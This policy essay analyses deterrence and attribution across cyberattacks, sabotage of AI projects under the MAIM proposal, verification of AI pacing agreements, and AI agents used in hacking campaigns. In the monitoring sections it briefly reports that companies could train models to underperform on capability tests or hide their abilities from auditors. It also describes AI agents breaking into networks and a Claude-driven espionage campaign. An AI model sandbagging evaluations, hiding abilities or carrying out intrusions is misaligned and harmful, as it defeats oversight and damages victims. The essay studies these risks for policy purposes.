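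An agreement can avoid much of the attribution delay by punishing any party that refuses an inspection, because everyone can see a refusal at once. The penalty has to be about as large as the one for the violation, or a guilty party will refuse, accept the smaller penalty and carry on. But an innocent party may also refuse, because it has secrets to protect. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they took its incomplete cooperation with inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, and afterwards they found no stockpiles. A guilty party can also agree to inspections in principle and then spend weeks negotiating over access, which may give it enough time to complete the violation.

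The parties can also set the limit earlier, by forbidding a step that a violator must take long before the point at which it can no longer be punished. If the step comes nine months before that point instead of three, attribution arrives in time in 78% of cases, and a penalty of 100 deters gains of up to 60. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies similar reasoning to nuclear material. Its traditional goal is to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, but it allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes much longer to turn into a bomb.

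An earlier limit catches more harmless activity, because many actors take the first steps towards a weapon for peaceful reasons. If the chance of punishing an innocent actor rose from 10% to 30%, the threat would deter only actors who stood to gain less than 40. This is still better than 25, but innocent actors would be punished three times as often, and some might refuse to join the agreement. Early steps also tend to leave fainter traces. If attribution took 18 months on average instead of six, the chance of it arriving in time would fall back to 39%.

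## Denial and resilience as substitutes for punishment

A defence that makes violations fail works even if the culprit is identified late or never. It lowers the expected gain for every potential violator, including those the defender has never heard of. Punishment can still help, because the more violators fear it, the less effective the defence needs to be.

### How much denial can replace a threat

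Adding the chance of failure to the violator's calculation gives

payoff from violating = chance of success × gain − added chance of punishment × penalty.

As before, only the added risk of punishment matters. Suppose success is worth 10, the penalty is 20, and violating raises the chance of punishment by 20 percentage points. Violating therefore adds 4 to the expected penalty, so it has no expected gain once the chance of success falls to 40%. The table shows how this threshold changes with the quality of attribution.

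| Added chance of punishment | Success rate at which violating stops paying | The same, if each attempt also costs the violator 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% (no denial needed) | 100% |
| 40% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% | 10% |

If nobody is ever punished, denial deters attackers only if it is perfect or if trying takes a lot of time and resources. This is why Nye stresses defences that use up both.

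The formula assumes that the defender punishes failed attempts as readily as successful ones. If it punishes only successes, the payoff becomes

chance of success × (gain − added chance of punishment × penalty),

which in the example is 6 times the chance of success. That is positive however good the defences are, so violating always pays unless the attempt itself costs something. A defender that ignores failed attacks therefore loses much of the deterrence its defences could provide.

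### Denial, resilience and disruption

Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in 1959, when denial meant stopping an enemy from seizing territory and punishment meant nuclear retaliation. Denial threatens less damage than punishment, but the aggressor can be more certain of facing it and can estimate the damage more easily, according to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Snyder also separated deterrence, which affects an enemy's intentions, from defence, which reduces its ability to do harm. The same forces can do both, so denial remains useful if deterrence fails, as *Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out. It adds that a state can demonstrate its defences in exercises, whereas a willingness to punish is harder to demonstrate.

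Yamashita also gives a condition for deterrence from the political scientist Alexander George:

chance of retaliation × (cost + expected damage) > (1 − chance of retaliation) × benefit.

With a total loss of 20 and a benefit of 10, deterrence requires a chance of retaliation above one-third. George's version assumes that the aggressor gets the benefit only if it escapes retaliation. That assumption fits an invader whom the defender might drive back, but a thief can be punished and still keep what it stole.

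Resilience reduces what a successful violation achieves. If a victim's backups cut an attacker's gain from 10 to 5, the attack in the first example stops being worthwhile when its success rate falls to 80%, rather than 40%. Nye's examples range from expensive measures, such as stockpiling spare generators, to cheap ones, such as training sailors to navigate by the stars in case satellite positioning fails. Nye also suggests that Japan might have judged the attack on Pearl Harbor differently if it had understood how well the United States could recover.

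A defender can also disrupt attackers before they act, for example by disabling their servers. Unlike a lock or a backup, disruption requires some idea of where the attackers are, so it depends on attribution more than denial does.

A victim can hurt an attacker without identifying it. Nye points out that the victim can publish the code used in the attack, so that others can repair the flaws the code exploits. This hurts an attacker that spent heavily on finding unknown flaws. It would hurt less if the attacker had stolen its tools, as Turla did from the Iranians.

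### Entanglement and norms

Nye adds two other ways of dissuading attackers. One is entanglement, in which an attack would also hurt the attacker because the two sides depend on each other. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank warned that this would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. A cyberattack that crippled the American economy would similarly hurt China, whether or not anyone traced it.

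Norms work through reputation, so they require at least some attribution. Nye doubts that governments could ban cyberweapons as they banned chemical weapons, because the same program can be harmless or malicious depending on its user, and a state could quickly rebuild a stockpile it had destroyed. A taboo on certain targets looks more practical, and in 2015 a group of UN experts focused on protecting civilian facilities rather than banning particular code.

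In Nye's scheme, which Uribe and colleagues reproduce, denial works against small states and non-state groups but not against the most sophisticated intruders, while entanglement mainly restrains major powers such as China. North Korea is hard to deter by either method because it has skilled hackers and few economic ties to lose.

### The case for persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that deterrence is the wrong concept for cyberattacks too mild to count as armed attacks, because these happen constantly and deterrence has therefore already failed. According to Uribe and colleagues, Fischerkeller and Harknett instead propose staying in continuous contact with adversaries and using cyber operations rather than threats to gain an advantage. US Cyber Command adopted this approach, now usually called persistent engagement, in its 2018 vision, along with greater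 resilience and "defending forward", which means confronting attackers outside one's own networks.

The argument is attractive when the culprit is uncertain because a defender can obstruct a server being used to prepare an attack without proving who carried out an earlier one. The defender can also act on weaker evidence, since taking a server offline does less damage than a military strike.

But the defender still has to identify the right server. If an attacker has taken over another country's machines, disrupting them hurts that country and may look like aggression. Uribe and colleagues note that one side may regard an intrusion as defensive reconnaissance while the other sees preparation for an attack. An innocent country that finds a foreign military in its networks has reason to fear an attack, which could start the kind of spiral described earlier.

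Harknett challenged Nye's account in *Correspondence* (Harknett and Nye, 2017). Nye (2019) later called persistent engagement "a useful addition to the arsenal" but said it suits only some attacks. Its supporters often expect rivals to learn the limits of acceptable behaviour from repeated clashes. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye replies that more explicit communication may help. That seems sensible, since a country can hardly learn a limit from a clash if it isn't sure who it clashed with or why.

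### What defences cannot do

If a threat of punishment deters attackers, the defender never has to carry it out, but it has to pay for defences every year, even if nobody attacks. It also has to build them to withstand the strongest attacker it hopes to stop. Nye thinks ordinary security measures can eliminate most attacks by unskilled users, but expects at least some intrusions by major powers to get through most defences.

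If nobody punishes failed attacks, an attacker loses little by trying again. An attacker that tries 20 times, with an independent 10% chance of success each time, has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If success is worth 10, each attempt is worth 1 on average, so the attacker keeps trying as long as an attempt uses resources worth less than that. An expected penalty of 4 per attempt would stop it. Defenders can also learn from each failure they notice and make the next attempt harder.

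Resilience has a different limit because some harms are irreversible. Backups can restore files that an attacker has encrypted, but they do not help if the attacker publishes the files, as the Iranian group posing as the Chaos ransomware gang did. Preparation also cannot restore lost lives. In addition, resilience deters only attackers whose gain depends on the victim's loss. A spy who copies a design gains just as much if the victim's systems are running again an hour later.

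### Do better defences reduce attacks or move them?

Suppose an attacker can choose between two banks. An attack on either one succeeds 60% of the time, for a gain of 10, and carries an expected penalty of 4, so each attack is worth 2 on average. If one bank cuts the success rate to 30%, an attack on it loses 1 on average. But the attacker can move to the other bank, in which case the total number of attacks stays the same.

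Nye expects good defences to divert some criminals and terrorists to "other acts and means", but gives no figures. No one seems to have measured how much this happens with cyberattacks, and doing so would be hard because a victim seldom knows which other targets its attacker considered.

Research on terrorism and ordinary crime provides better evidence. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but was followed by more assassinations. The findings for ordinary crime are more encouraging. In a 2009 review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers found displacement in 26% of the cases they examined. In 27% they found the opposite, with reductions extending to places or types of crime that the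 project had not targeted.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. A burglar who acts on an easy opportunity may give up when it disappears, while a terrorist group with a fixed political aim looks for another way to pursue it. States that spy or sabotage are probably more like the terrorist group, so the crime figures may overstate how well denial works against them. A remote attacker can also switch targets without travelling.

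Whether attackers can see the defences matters too. In 1998 Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so they couldn't avoid those cars, and thefts fell overall.

### Showing defences and spreading them

*Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) examines when it helps to let attackers see local defences. In a Colonel Blotto game, two generals each divide their troops among several battlefields. This version has two battlefields, each guard can capture one attacker, and an attacking soldier refuses to go if the chance of capture seems too high.

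Suppose two attackers will each accept up to a 40% risk of capture. They are sent to different places, and both guards are at one of them. If the attackers know how many guards are at each place but not where they will be sent, each sees a 50% risk of capture and refuses to attack. If they know their destinations, the one sent to the unguarded place attacks and gets through.

Visible defences can also help. Suppose four attackers will each accept a risk of up to 60%. Three are sent to a place with two guards, and the fourth to a place with none. If they don't know their destinations, each estimates a 50% risk, so all four attack and both places fall. If they do know, the three sent to the guarded place see a 67% risk and refuse, so only the unguarded place falls.

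Mott and colleagues prove that if the ratio of guards to attackers is higher than the risk attackers tolerate, revealing local conditions can only hurt the defender. Otherwise, it can only help. A well-defended country should therefore hide its weak spots, while a poorly defended one may gain by showing where it is strong.

Spreading the guards out can make secrecy unnecessary. In the first example, if there were one guard at each place, each attacker would face a risk of at least 50%, even if both attacked the same place. Neither would attack, even if they could see where the guards were. This works only if there are enough guards to make every place too risky.

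In the model, guards catch attackers in the act, so attribution is not a problem. Most cyber defences block an intrusion without catching the intruder, who risks little beyond wasted effort. The result therefore applies more directly to borders and buildings than to networks.

### How denial and punishment affect each other

Good defences can make attribution easier by removing weak attackers from the list of suspects. Suppose ten groups attack equally often, and a clue is three times as likely to point to the real culprit as to any other particular group. When the clue points to one group, there is a 25% chance that the group is guilty. If better defences stop eight of the groups and the clue points to one of the remaining two, the chance rises to 75%. A defender that needs 60% certainty can now punish, even though its forensic methods have not improved.

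When fewer attacks succeed, investigators also have more time for each one. Nye similarly argues that governments can concentrate on the most sophisticated intruders if basic security keeps out the rest. In Baliga and colleagues' model, defences that discourage one suspect also lead the others to attack less, because of contagion.

Snyder saw that denial could make a threat of punishment more or less believable. American troops in West Berlin could not have held off the Soviet army for long, but an attack would have killed some of them, which made American retaliation more likely. But a state that invests heavily in defence may appear to doubt its own threats. Resilience can also make punishment harder to justify, since the public may see little reason to risk conflict over an attack that did no lasting damage.

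### Cheaper proofs of security

Denial has started to take less work in software. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program can't fail in specified ways, but it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

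Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proofs, because a small, separate program checks every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, since the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again.

Proving a library secure is attractive for deterrence because one proof can protect the many programs that use the library against every attacker, known or unknown. An attacker also can't avoid the protection by switching to another target that uses the same verified code, as it could if only one company had strengthened its defences.

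The guarantees are narrow, however. They cover 239 entry points where test programs feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux.

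A program can also be insecure without crashing, for instance by showing one customer another's records. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To rule them out, somebody must state exactly what the program should do, which is often the hard part.

Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them. Anthropic used another model, Mythos Preview, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported an estimated 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,587. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that the software's maintainers have become a major bottleneck. Until they fix a flaw and users install the fix, attackers with similar tools can also find the flaw and exploit it.

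Even perfect code would leave attackers other ways into a network. A senior official at US Cyber Command told Nye that almost every serious intrusion into American military networks had involved human error.

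## Deterring forbidden AI projects with many possible violators

A state can also practise denial offensively, by sabotaging a rival's project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterring states from seeking a decisive advantage through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both the project and the sabotage may be secret, so it may be unclear who is running the project or who sabotaged it.

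### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. Their responses can escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but under MAIM the rivals act before anybody has attacked them.

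Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat is real because advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They add that most AI companies have lax security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They also want rivals to discuss where the limits lie, allow inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a race.

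Critics doubt that states could monitor their rivals closely enough to use the threat of sabotage well. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are an unreliable measure of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less hardware than American rivals. The United States could miss a similar advance, or it could see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage that service by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is fair, but a state that has threatened sabotage will be under more pressure to act on a false alarm.

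It is also unclear what should trigger the sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this the "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would lead to nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a national power cut, while AI research is being automated gradually. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems were starting to help build their successors across the industry. A ban on "fully autonomous" research does not specify how much of this help would violate it.

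Finally, sabotage may not hurt the violator enough to deter it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would mostly delay a project, since developers can go back to a version of the model saved before the damage. In the tabletop exercises its author has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and both kept going. In a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If a project costs 100 and success is worth 1,000, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time.

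Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to allow inspections would reveal its intentions. This argument supports slowing the race more strongly than stopping it. MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can monitor it. The earlier limit would delay some of the benefits of AI.

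### Who is running the project, and who sabotaged it?

Wildeford and Delaney list poor attribution as one way AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage deters a project whether or not its owner could trace the saboteur.

A saboteur has to know which project to attack. If a forbidden project could be at any of five sites and the evidence doesn't favour one, an attack on a single site has a 20% chance of hitting the right one. Attacking all five would damage four legitimate projects, possibly in several countries.

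Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American project, since the United States could respond with nuclear weapons. If China expected to remain anonymous, it would have less to fear, and its threat of sabotage would be easier to believe. But the United States might then blame China for sabotage by Russia, and a third country could sabotage the project in the hope of starting a fight between them.

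A target may not need to know which rival attacked it if they all object to the same thing. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) describes a model by Joseph in which several states could be behind each attack. The target learns to avoid behaviour that regularly precedes attacks. But it has to notice the attacks first, and a project that could win the race in one attempt leaves little time for learning.

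### Sabotage that looks like failure

Vićić and colleagues study sabotage that the target doesn't notice at all. In their model, state B is working on a project and uses its results so far to judge the chance of success. State A threatens sanctions if B continues, and may also secretly interfere so that B's results look worse than they should. To isolate this effect, the model assumes that the interference does no real damage. B estimates its chance of success as

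apparent chance × [1 + γ × probability that A is interfering],

where γ measures how strongly interference distorts the results. B gives up if this estimate, multiplied by the value of success, is less than the cost of the sanctions.

Suppose success is worth 100, sanctions cost 30, and interference halves the apparent chance of success (γ = 1). If interference were impossible, B would give up when its true chance was below 30%. The table shows what happens when interference is possible.

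| Probability B assigns to interference | B gives up without interference if its true chance is below | B gives up with interference if its true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 17% | 33% |
| 100% | 15% | 30% |

Interference works best on a target that doesn't expect it. If B is certain that A is interfering, B corrects for it fully and gives up at 30%, just as it would if nobody could interfere. If A then stopped, B would keep correcting and would give up only below 15%. So A has to keep spending on its operations just to avoid making B bolder.

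The model holds B's suspicion fixed after B sees poor results, although poor results are a sign of interference. If B updated properly, and all chances of success were equally likely beforehand, the 50% in the second row would fall to 45%, but the pattern would be the same.

Stuxnet inspired the model. Operators might expect up to 10% of centrifuges to fail in normal use, and at Natanz the share may have exceeded 20%. Iran fired scientists over the failures. Sabotage of AI training might be similarly hard to recognize, since Hendrycks and colleagues note that the unpredictability of training can hide it. MIRI is more doubtful, because developers track a model's performance closely during training. The deterrence model requires that B avoid some cost by giving up, and that cost could be the price of computing just as well as sanctions.

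Applied to MAIM, the model suggests a conflict between two aims, though Vićić and colleagues do not discuss AI projects. MAIM requires every state to expect sabotage, but that expectation makes disguised sabotage ineffective. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, but a rival that blames its own engineers receives no warning. A developer that expects sabotage might make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for an ordinary bug.

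### Five developers and one limit

No one seems to have modelled or tested how AI developers would behave if a breach could not be traced to the developer responsible. The following example applies general models of deterrence to these developers, so its numbers are illustrative.

Five developers, A to E, have pledged not to train AI models above a certain size, and an agency enforces the pledge. Each developer has 100 opportunities to exceed the limit. The agency notices every breach and finds a clue, such as an unexplained order for chips. The clue points to the true violator 60% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. The agency punishes a developer when it is at least 50% sure that the developer is guilty.

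At first, each developer uses 10 of its opportunities. Then A decides that a lead is worth more than it had thought, and uses 50.

| | At first | Only A has changed | After the others adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches by A | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Breaches by each of the others | 10 | 10 | about 17 |
| Chance that B is guilty when a clue points to B | 60% | 43% | 50% |
| All breaches | 50 | 90 | about 117 |

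A's breaches make the other four less suspect, so they breach the limit more often too, which is the contagion that Baliga and colleagues found.

B can also use A's reputation deliberately, perhaps by renting computers from A's usual supplier. Suppose B disguises all 10 of its original breaches as A's while the other three stay at 10. When a clue points to A, the chance that B is responsible is only 23%, and the agency punishes A. If B imitated C instead, the chance would be 43%, because C commits fewer breaches of its own.

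The agency could respond to any breach by punishing all five, but a single shared penalty deters each of them less when the others violate more. If the penalty is 100 and each of the other four violates 10% of the time, the threat deters B from breaches worth less than 66. If A instead violates half the time and the other three still violate 10% of the time, it deters B only from breaches worth less than 36.

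Punishing everyone also preserves the violator's lead in a race. If the agency suspends all training for six months, the violator keeps the model it has already built, and the other four lose the time they need to catch up. If the developers instead punish a breach by abandoning the pledge, the violator starts the new race ahead. A penalty has to remove that lead, for example by forcing the violator to delete the model, and the agency can do this only if it knows whose model it is.

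The threat also depends on how quickly the lead becomes decisive. Suppose the agency would punish A after 60% of its breaches, but takes four months on average to identify it. Using the same timing model as before, a penalty of 100 has these effects:

| Time from breach to decisive advantage | Attribution arrives in time | Gains the penalty deters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 12% | below 7 |
| 3 months | 53% | below 32 |
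| 12 months | 95% | below 57 |

Experts disagree about which row is realistic. Hendrycks and Khoja report that MIRI's author, David Abecassis, thinks an intelligence recursion could take days to weeks, but they say most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, no plausible penalty would deter a developer that expected to succeed, and the limit would have to forbid a much earlier step.

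Two proposals from the research organisation RAND would instead make a lead less decisive, which would also give investigators more time. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on resilience, and draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

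### Where AI differs from the models

In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers affect one another only through the defender's suspicions. AI developers also compete with one another, so if A breaks the limit, B may break it too for fear of falling behind. B would have this motive even if attribution were perfect. Competition could therefore make the contagion stronger than in the example.

But competitors also want the violator caught, unlike the attackers in the model. They know the technology and hire each other's staff, so they may notice a breach before the agency does. They would also gain from false accusations, so the agency would need evidence it could check.

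Some developers may benefit from another's breach by stealing or learning from the resulting model. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because the American models available for Chinese companies to steal or learn from would be less capable. Copying also makes the violator harder to identify, since a developer with a surprisingly good model may have trained it in breach of the limit or taken it from another developer that did.

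Physical evidence should make AI projects easier to attribute than cyberattacks. A hacker can work through a server in another country, but a large data centre has an owner and a location. However, outsiders can't see whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may learn to spread the work over many smaller sites, which would remove much of the advantage in attribution.

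The models also treat a violation as a single event, but a developer could exceed a limit a little at a time. If inspectors can measure computing use only to within 10%, they have to tolerate readings up to 10% above the limit. All five developers can then gradually exceed the limit by up to 10% together without any of them standing out. Setting the official limit 10% lower would solve this for computing. This is harder for the share of research that AI carries out, which nobody measures so precisely.

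### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says such tools do not yet exist and proposes no way to detect or punish breaches.

The AI Futures Project followed in August with four options for American companies:

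- a temporary pause, for instance by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research with published results (perhaps 25%)
- a rule that only AI models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research
- a ceiling on the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors

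Auditors with extensive access to each company would check compliance. The group expects companies to look for loopholes. A company could have an outside customer generate training data and then buy it back, so the rules would forbid such purchases. A company could also train its models to do badly on capability tests, but auditors might discover this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks.

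Amodei's September essay proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would add risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

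### Would the monitoring identify the violator?

Fudenberg and colleagues showed that cooperation is much easier to sustain when breaches by different parties leave different evidence. The monitoring methods differ a good deal in how well they distinguish one party's breach from another's.

| What monitors examine | Does it reveal a breach? | Does it separate the developers? |
|---|---|---|
| A country's total chip supply or electricity use | Sometimes | No |
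| Data centres, from outside | Rarely, since their use is hidden | Yes, by owner |
| Chip locations and data centre inspections | Yes, at known sites | Yes |
| Each company's work, through evaluators or auditors | Yes, if they see enough | Yes |
| Whistleblowers' reports | If somebody talks | Yes |
| The abilities of each company's models | Yes, unless the models hide them | Mostly, unless one copied another |

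National totals are therefore useful mainly for showing when a closer look is needed. Evaluators inside each company can both detect a breach and identify the culprit, and they help narrow the list of suspects even when they find nothing. Suppose exactly one of five equally suspect developers has committed a breach, and an evaluator would discover a breach at its own company 80% of the time. If only one company has an evaluator, and that evaluator finds nothing, suspicion of that company falls from 20% to about 5%. If four companies have evaluators and none finds a breach, suspicion of the fifth rises from 20% to 56%.

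So a company that voluntarily admits evaluators, as Anthropic has, protects itself from wrongful blame and makes it harder for the others to hide. The calculation assumes that the evaluators are independent, that everybody believes them, and that the violator is one of the five rather than a secret project elsewhere.

### Who would punish a breach?

Identifying a violator achieves little unless it faces consequences. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The objection applies when companies admit evaluators voluntarily, since they then risk mainly their reputations. But Amodei also wants governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators.

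The AI Futures Project puts more weight on penalties. It suggests that if they were harsh enough, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies use their computing power. It also worries that a government might punish companies it dislikes. Judgements about risk leave more room for such abuse than limits on computing, which apply to every company equally. Under the basic condition for deterrence, a government that punished its critics regardless of their conduct would give them no reason to comply.

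Lawsuits are another way to punish violators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, in proportion to their fault, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own. Liability usually requires that someone has already been harmed, so it would do little against a breach whose only effect so far was to put one company ahead.

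None of these penalties would reach a project in another country. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that an international agreement is likely to be necessary, because making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

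Preparations for an agreement are at an early stage. In August, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in September. Amodei's second essay welcomes White House steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can help with accidents, but a government running a secret project would not report it.

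An agreement that placed evaluators only in American companies could also misdirect suspicion. After an unexplained breach, clean reports from the evaluators would shift blame towards Chinese developers, and innocent ones would have no comparable way to clear themselves.

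## Cyberattacks by AI agents and the widening circle of suspects

An AI developer can also come under suspicion for a cyberattack it never planned. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without human help, can now break into computer networks, which makes attribution harder. More people can mount serious attacks, so the defender has more suspects. Attackers that use the same AI models leave similar traces, so the traces are less useful for identifying the attacker. An agent may also attack without anyone ordering it, in which case there may be nobody whom a threat of punishment could have deterred.

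### More actors able to attack

Uribe and colleagues argued that few actors can carry out the most severe cyberattacks, which keeps the list of suspects short. AI agents may change that. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

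The institute had not planted a way into the network. But nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. So the test doesn't show that any customer could do the same to a real company. The result is still evidence of fast progress. According to AI Security Institute figures, the best model in April 2026 completed an attack on an easier network in only three of ten attempts.

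Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In 2025 these models were six to ten months behind the best models in hacking ability, and the AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap. If the gap stays below ten months, people could run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines by October 2027. The institute cautions, however, that its finding is not a prediction of whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability.

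The table shows how suspicion changes with more suspects and weaker clues. It assumes that all suspects attack equally often and that a clue points to one of them. The clue is either 20 times or five times as likely to point to the real culprit as to any other particular suspect.

| Number of suspects | Suspicion after a clue with a ratio of 20 | Suspicion after a clue with a ratio of 5 | Ratio needed for 60% certainty |
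|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 56% | 6 |
| 20 | 51% | 21% | 29 |
| 100 | 17% | 5% | 149 |

A defender that must be 60% certain before punishing could do so only in the case with five suspects and the stronger clue. The table overstates the problem if most of the newcomers seldom attack, because suspicion depends on how often suspects attack, not on how many could. For example, a teenager with a capable agent may have no interest in a foreign ministry's files. But if the newcomers do attack, contagion will lead the established attackers to attack more too.

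Cheap agents also weaken deterrence by denial. Nye wanted defences that use up an attacker's time and resources, but an attacker that pays $168 per attempt can afford to fail many times.

### Shared tools and fainter traces

Investigators have often recognised hacking groups by their private tools, the language in their code and their habitual mistakes. If an AI model writes the code, investigators may learn more from its style about the model than about the group. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers built their tool from two publicly available frameworks. The Israeli security company Dream could not determine which AI model they had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack by AI agents without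 naming a source.

Attackers who use shared models can still sometimes be identified, though. Lee also cites the Taiwanese company TeamT5, which found that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. TeamT5 could say this only because it still recognised the groups. An attacker's targets and servers may identify it even if its code does not.

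Distinctive tools also did not always lead to quick punishment. Lee describes a group of Chinese contractors that had built its own scanning system and operated from May 2018 until June 2026. The US Justice Department did not seize the system's internet domains until August 2026.

### What the companies that host models can see

AI can also make attribution easier. Many attackers use a model that runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can log their instructions and the model's actions. The developer may therefore see an attack from the attacker's side, including attempts that the victims never noticed.

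In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude and spent about ten days mapping the espionage campaign behind it, which it disclosed that November. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls the campaign the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. Anthropic found that the attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions.

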